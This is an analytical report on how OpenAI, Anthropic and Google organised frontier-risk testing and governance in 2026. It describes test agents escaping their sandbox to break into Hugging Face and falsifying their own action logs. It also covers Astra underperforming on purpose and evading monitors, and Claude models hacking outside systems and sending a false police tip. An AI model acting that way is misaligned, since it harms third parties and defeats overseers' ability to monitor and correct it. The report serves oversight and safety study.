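Jan Leike, who led Superalignment until he resigned in May 2024, is the only former safety leader quoted by name in the coverage as criticising the change. TNW wrote that he had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of building shiny products. But Goldman had reported almost the same phrase from his resignation posts two years earlier. He may have repeated it to the Financial Times, or the newspaper may have quoted the old post, in which case he wasn't commenting on the 2026 change.

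The Financial Times also spoke to people with broader worries about the company, one of whom described "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball" (quoted in Calcalist). The paper reported frustration and burnout among staff after repeated changes. Reorganising has this drawback even if the new arrangement is better, since testers who expect another new manager in six months have less reason to start long projects.

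In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak agreed that the Hugging Face incident called for a change of culture as well as technical repairs, but said he saw "some hopeful signs", which he attributed largely to closer collaboration between security staff and researchers. Someone could agree with him and still want a separate team to test whether the finished model would help users with weapons.

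Mowshowitz, who has often criticised OpenAI's safety work, concluded from Carroll's remarks that the Preparedness team had not closed in any meaningful sense. He accepted that OpenAI might have needed a reorganisation and called Scandinaro's new job an excellent use of his talents. But he wondered about Conway's law, the observation that what an organisation builds tends to mirror how its people communicate. For example, if OpenAI's biology and cyber groups rarely talk, their tests may miss a danger that involves both fields.

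He was more suspicious of the July merger. The Hugging Face incident had convinced him that alignment had to be part of every training task, which a safety group can't manage if it sees a model only when it is nearly finished. He had some sympathy for combining research and safety if safety came first, but feared that in practice the safety teams would report to the research teams and get fewer resources. He said he was extending trust to OpenAI on Preparedness, and that if this trust proved misplaced, he would believe much less of what the company says or promises.

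## The Hugging Face incident and the Astra release: evaluation before and after the change

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Preparedness team ended in late July 2026. By then OpenAI had missed several warnings about models it was testing. Five weeks later it released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. The missed warnings and the release give some evidence of how the company's testing worked before and after the change.

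### The missed warnings

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for these tests, in line with its rules on elicitation. But the Preparedness Framework's section on testing has no rules for containing a model with safeguards switched off during a test. Better elicitation therefore makes a test more dangerous, and the testers depend on security colleagues to notice if something goes wrong.

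In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described three occasions when its staff saw part of the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent (a model working on its own with software tools) using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

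Late on 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software service, and the next day responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The company says the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. By 8 July agents had found another way out, and on 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The first warning had come more than six weeks earlier, the second two weeks earlier and the third six days earlier.

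The responders of 27 June had also found the message board, eight days before the leaders dealt with the damaged service. The usual summary, that one team knew and the leaders didn't, leaves these responders out. So the information didn't spread from the team that saw it in May, and later it didn't get from one security response to the next. The second failure is hard to blame on the distance between safety staff and model builders, since the same security function presumably handled both responses.

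OpenAI remained unaware of its own part in the break-in for another week. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public, with its normal safeguards on, in the same week that test copies were taking part in the intrusion, which nobody at the company had noticed.

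OpenAI hasn't explained why the earlier observations didn't get through, and no independent investigator has published an answer. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said it was still reviewing its processes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They didn't cover the training incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

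The public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what. Lawyers may eventually get a fuller one. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and the outside investigation found that at least a fifth of those in its dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified entries, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people. But people also read those transcripts, so evaluation teams now need a way to check that their logs are genuine.

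### Integration or a single owner

All three missed warnings came before Mark Chen's memo of 10 July on merging safety with research and before the reported split of Preparedness, so neither change can have caused them. The missed warnings may still help show which arrangement works better.

The best argument for integration comes from a gap in monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier models in internal use and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The research model was in neither group because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Researchers who work with a model every day are more likely to notice that it has become unexpectedly capable than a safety group that first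 sees it shortly before release.

This was arguably also a failure of forecasting, which was one of the Preparedness team's named duties until April 2025. Nobody can say whether a monthly forecast would have been accurate for this model.

The team in May was close enough to the model to see the problem, but OpenAI had no one who received reports from both research and security and could recognise them as the same problem. This supports having a single owner. It is weak support for having a head of Preparedness, because OpenAI had one at the time and there is no sign that the job included handling incidents in research.

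The incident is better evidence for putting someone in charge of incidents than for either way of organising the testers. OpenAI's remedies fit that reading. The company is writing an escalation protocol that will define which behaviours must raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI observed that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Specialists of both kinds therefore need to respond to the same alarm, which they can do whether or not they share a manager.

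Under the new system, automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be the most useful change, because on 27 June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run.

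OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at catching these behaviours, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. Also, the alert of 27 June did go off, and the responders found the message board but misjudged what it meant.

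Current and former employees complained to Wired in August about commercial pressure, which may have affected that decision. Such pressure would be consistent with OpenAI restarting the cybersecurity tests within two days of discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, but nobody has shown that a deadline influenced the restart. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta, which organise this work differently, both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

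### Astra and the rule on Critical models

According to OpenAI, Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, a different model from the same family regained administrator access to one of the company's internal services on 19 July. So when Astra's test results came in a few weeks later, OpenAI had recently seen what such a model could do.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified Critical-level safeguards.

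On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test it. Other work on Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

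OpenAI stopped much of its training that summer, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, after which it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. If the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its models' involvement, it ended before the finding about Astra. On 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

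| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the April 2025 framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical; paused only the Astra work that failed the new security requirements | Extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it |
| 18 August | Kept its largest training run on hold and continued smaller ones | A halt at Critical, with no exception for smaller runs |
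| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Development may resume once OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk; leadership decides |

Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on when the rule began to apply. On a lenient reading, the rule requires a halt only after OpenAI has found a model to be Critical. The company announced that finding on 1 September and described the safeguards in the same post, so on this reading no halt was required. But a company could then always avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards before its assessment.

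Read strictly, OpenAI's instructions on Critical models required the halt to begin on 7 August, because they also cover models the company forecasts will reach the threshold. By that standard OpenAI didn't comply, since it never fully stopped developing Astra. But a complete stop would also have hindered safety work. Engineers can't test safeguards on a model they aren't allowed to run, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved Astra workloads into more secure environments.

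OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It accepted real delays and added a stage, absent from the 2025 text, in which a model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it. But the company decided which work to pause as it went along, and an outsider could not have predicted from the framework what it would do.

The framework also requires OpenAI to have "specified" Critical-level safeguards, and it is doubtful that the company has done so in any general sense. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-defended systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible, but they do not set a level of performance that a future model would have to reach.

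OpenAI had also expected to update the framework first, but did not. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described most of the framework as dating from 2023, although the company had revised much of it in April 2025. Pachocki told reporters that day of an "incredible feeling of urgency". The company stressed that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the breach.

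There was no sign of a third version of the framework by the start of December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offers some early guidelines and says OpenAI is still "working on a framework" for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards from research to release but doesn't replace the existing framework. The governance document of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, doesn't replace it either. OpenAI therefore appears to be selling a Critical model under rules it wrote before it had specified any safeguards for one.

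### Who decided

The decision on Astra should have gone from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to the chief executive, with the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) overseeing it. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September used "we" throughout and mentioned neither SAG nor the SSC. They do not indicate whether SAG asked for more testing, whether anyone objected to the release, or whether the SSC reviewed it.

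The technical report on the Hugging Face incident is slightly more informative. In it, OpenAI wrote that its investigation and remedies had gone through its "established safety governance processes", which it said included SAG and the SSC, but it didn't attribute any particular decision or change to either.

Several people who would normally have been involved had just moved or left, including Sandhini Agarwal, who led SAG in 2025. It is unclear who chaired SAG when it faced the framework's first Critical finding.

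Even so, OpenAI reached its conclusion one night and published it the next day, which counts against the fear that bad news from the testers would not reach the company's leaders. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI's models had broken into another company less than a month earlier, so managers were unlikely to dismiss a warning about hacking that week. A borderline result in biology during a quiet month would be a better test of the new reporting lines.

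### How thoroughly OpenAI tested Astra

According to the Financial Times, the Preparedness team had been gone for about a week when OpenAI announced the Astra finding, so the tests and the expertise behind them must mostly date from before the change. The results can show whether OpenAI kept testing properly, but they reveal little about whether the new arrangement will be good at designing the next tests.

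The testing for cyberattacks looks careful. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. The testers worried that it might have seen some of the material in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. This follows the sequence in the framework, which describes automated tests first and then a deeper study to check them.

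OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows few of the signs of decline one might look for after a team closes. OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. It introduced a new set of alignment tests, and took half the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to train Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

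The safeguards against misuse improved but still depend on several layers working together. Without the released product's additional protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate detection systems have to handle the requests that get past the model. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

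Some of the alignment results should be read with more caution. For one test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI reported this on 1 September, two days before Astra's release. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to the incident, and added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If Astra's training had included similar situations, a score of zero would show that it had learned to behave well in those, but would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in unfamiliar ones.

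OpenAI made another correction on 22 September, to some health results from a misconfigured evaluation. Haste could cause such a mistake, but it could as easily happen in a well-run team. The dated change log at least lets readers see what the company corrected.

Most worryingly, Astra could evade monitoring when testers told it to. It could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Evaluators rely on low scores to indicate low ability, and OpenAI uses the same kind of monitoring as a second layer of defence in the released product. Under the April 2025 framework, the case for a Critical model's safeguards must hold up against any ability testers find in the model to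 undermine them.

OpenAI responds that Astra mostly did these things when instructed to, and that in the company's other tests the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. That is a reasonable defence of the release, but it makes the case depend more on alignment tests whose limits OpenAI acknowledged a few days later. OpenAI was also candid to publish the result, which it did on the day it began selling the model.

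The company has since proposed that all leading developers be required to pass safety checks before building more capable models, and that the first check cover this problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has not specified the threshold that would trigger the check or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

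## Anthropic: the Frontier Red Team, the Responsible Scaling Officer and outside review

Anthropic has reorganised its catastrophic-risk testers, but there are no reports that it closed a team. In March 2026 it moved them into a new research institute, about two weeks after it replaced its safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's work several times that year. As a result, there is better evidence than at most companies of which problems the staff found on their own and which they missed.

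### Who tests and who decides

Several groups at Anthropic share the work. The Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities. Anthropic describes its job as stress-testing models to find the limits of what they can do. Alignment researchers test whether a model behaves as intended, and safeguards staff work on the filters that stop people misusing it.

One alignment group has also acted as an internal critic. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote a separate internal review, looking for flaws in the argument other employees had made, before METR reviewed it from outside.

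The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees this work under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the May 2025 version, the officer approves training and release decisions based on the test results, interprets the policy where it is unclear and receives anonymous reports from staff who think the company has broken it. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by comparison, can only make recommendations.

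Both people known to have served as Responsible Scaling Officer are cofounders of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. McCandlish seems to have returned to the post by November 2026, when *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) names him as the current officer. OpenAI had four heads of Preparedness in about the same period. A cofounder is harder for a chief executive to ignore than a recent hire. But Kaplan helped run the research whose results he had to judge, and any cofounder stands to gain a lot of money if the company succeeds.

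Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer had to send their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release went ahead. Anthropic set up the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, with the power to choose a growing share of the directors. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's directors could therefore expect to see the papers without asking, which OpenAI's directors could no longer count on after April 2025. However, the Trust can't block a particular release, and there is no known case of either body overruling the officer.

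### What changed in 2026

The new Anthropic Institute combined the Frontier Red Team with two groups that study how people use AI and how it affects the economy. Jack Clark, another cofounder, leads it as Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put its staff at about 30, drawn from all three groups. The institute's stated goals are to tell the world what Anthropic is learning about the challenges of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on the risks.

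Anthropic put its red team under someone whose job is public benefit, which is close to the opposite of OpenAI's July merger of safety with research. The likely weakness is also different, because a think tank exists to publish, while testing before a launch is repetitive work to a deadline, and much of it is never read outside the company. If the red team now spends more of its time on public research, another group has to take over the routine tests.

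It is unclear whether that has happened, or who now runs the evaluations before each release. In September 2026 Anthropic listed transcripts from the Frontier Red Team separately from those of many other evaluations, which suggests that the red team was still testing models and that other groups were too.

The change to the safety framework probably matters more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy set levels of AI capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. It no longer makes that promise unconditionally in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and an appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) covers commitments that relate to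 competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Those measures centre on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company describes the main dangers from its models and gives each danger a rating, with its reasons. The policy also has rules on how to choose outside reviewers, when to give them access and what their reviews should contain. By 8 July Anthropic had moved to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the same main sections.

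Under the old policy, an outsider could in principle ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the promised protection existed. A risk report, by contrast, is a long argument that someone has to read closely enough to notice a weak step, so internal critics and outside reviewers are more important than before.

Two people left in February, before the Institute existed. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned and posted a letter on X about how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere. Sharma gave no example of a skipped test or an unsafe release. Dylan Scandinaro left to become head of Preparedness at OpenAI.

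### The first risk report and a miscounted survey

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of employees about how they used Opus 4.6.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

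METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. Anthropic sent METR changes to the text, which METR expected to appear in the public version. The miscounted answer was a trivial mistake that a careful colleague with the survey data could have found, but it was an outsider who found it.

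A similar exchange had occurred in March over a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy dated 11 February and then a revised one dated 3 March, and again expected Anthropic to update the published version.

### The August report and the missing doubt

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. A blog post on the report's security content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for two of the four dangers it assesses, though neither went above "low". The two were misalignment in high-stakes settings and help with known chemical and biological weapons. In the weapons category, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous material). Anthropic found the gap itself, but very late. Better tests of the model's abilities wouldn't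 have found it sooner, because the fault was in the classifier.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were still not among the core dangers. He understood the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic had to deal with them in practice. He had a point, since two weeks earlier the company had disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems.

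The most important dispute was about AI research. If AI makes Anthropic's research much faster, new abilities may arrive before anyone knows how to control them, so the policy includes an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold.

The private version was less confident. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was therefore accurate, but a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that the company was some way short of two.

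METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's staff had produced the numbers and written down this doubt. METR found that the doubt had not reached the public, which more internal testing would not have fixed.

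#### How METR measured the acceleration

The review was part of a larger investigation. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR received scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and interviewed researchers. It did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models, so it was auditing Anthropic's records.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give results from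 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may show nothing useful.

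Few people can check any of this, which is its weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to publish their overall conclusions about risk and to say where a redaction mattered.

A shallower METR review two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Of the two reviews, METR could publish less of its evidence from the one in which it had seen more. A right of veto is worse for readers than redactions, even if the company never uses it, because readers might never hear of a review that the company blocked.

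#### Anthropic's response

McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked already crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without conceding that it had missed the crossing in July.

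The declaration came five days after METR published, and almost three months after a public report that gave little reason to expect it. Anthropic might have reached the same position anyway, as its models were improving quickly, but the timing makes it likely that METR's work at least brought the announcement forward.

A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the missing evidence. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions but refusing to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them. He also backed a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

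### Test models on the open internet

On 30 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. By September it had found a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

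Anthropic's staff had found the first three with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August, only because they were putting together files that METR had requested. In it they found an intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from January, about seven months earlier.

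Anthropic next searched roughly 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, because they contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

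The episode also suggests that outside help does not always make testing safer. An outside partner built the tests that went wrong, and the UK AI Security Institute, also an outside body, reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike OpenAI's new system, it doesn't first give staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Skipping that step does little harm in a test, because a false alarm only means running the test again. When Anthropic ran monitors over its recent evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own test environments. It did find several more misconfigurations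 that models had used, none of which led to external harm.

#### The disclosure of 9 October

A month later Anthropic reported a milder set of problems that its own staff had observed in evaluations and everyday internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that protected some data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

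In one case, which Fortune reported in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did no damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They were right to object, because an officer who believed the tip could have questioned an innocent person in that time.

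A classifier that looks for escapes might well have failed to flag this, because filling in a web form is ordinary behaviour for a model with internet access. Suspending internet access is cruder but more reliable, at least for evaluations. It doesn't address everyday internal use, where employees often need the model to be online.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He made the announcement in a sequel to his September essay calling for slower development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment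 and the security of its weights. He also wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Nobody inside or outside Anthropic is known to have found a specific problem that caused the delay. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to require a higher standard than the company had at the time, but didn't say whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, an evaluation team or the board had asked for it. METR's report and the summer's incidents may have influenced him, but he didn't present the delay as a response to either. Axios had reported six days earlier that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released.

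According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. That wait could give evaluators time to test a model before colleagues start building on it, which they have often lacked.

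Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought it too small. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to secure its weights, since that benefit doesn't depend on slowing the whole field.

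Anthropic can also reverse the decision. Amodei presented it as voluntary and, in the passage announcing it, named no test the new model's security or alignment must pass before training begins in January.

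## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: three other arrangements

Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have given any single team published duties like those OpenAI gave Preparedness in 2023. Google divides the work among several groups, and in 2026 it announced it was moving one of them from its AI laboratory to its policy division. Meta broke up a team that dealt with other problems, although the team's name suggests similar work. xAI has had very few safety staff to reorganise.

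### Google DeepMind

In February 2024 Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, gathered several of its safety teams into an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at Berkeley who had worked on self-driving cars at Waymo. One new team would study the safety of AGI. The others built safeguards into Gemini, first against everyday harms such as bad medical advice and risks to children.

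The AI responsibility team, which had about 90 people, tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The team also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, so it is unclear how many of its members worked on catastrophic risk.

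Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that "approves model releases". On paper, the forum has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But the forum is part of the laboratory whose models it reviews. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI rather than deciding whether to release particular models.

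Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds little about who decides, whereas OpenAI's rules at least make that clear. The framework's three sentences on governance mention a "comprehensive internal governance structure" and escalation procedures but neither the forum nor the council. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI called the section "thin" because it doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

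The GovAI critic still thought the new version was an improvement. Google had added a lower set of thresholds, for significant but not severe harm, which require it to assess and reduce some risks earlier. One covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The critic considered this the most important new threshold but found its definition vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it.

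Google's rules on repeat testing also leave a lot to judgement. The company must assess a new frontier model against its thresholds before first releasing it to outsiders, with a possible exception for small, low-risk trials. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Someone therefore has to decide, from general benchmarks and perhaps some lighter tests, whether to repeat the full assessment, and that decision is much easier for people who know what the developers changed.

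Google also considers competitors. It reasons that if equally capable models are already public with few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI's similar clause has two main conditions, public disclosure and staying more protective than the competitor, but Google attaches neither where it sets out this reasoning.

#### Into the laboratory, then out of it

In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind. It explained in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing. Two years later, OpenAI gave much the same reason for merging safety with research.

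Google had also restructured its Responsible Innovation team at the start of 2024. The team was a small ethics watchdog that had just lost its leader. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* places it in the global affairs division. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

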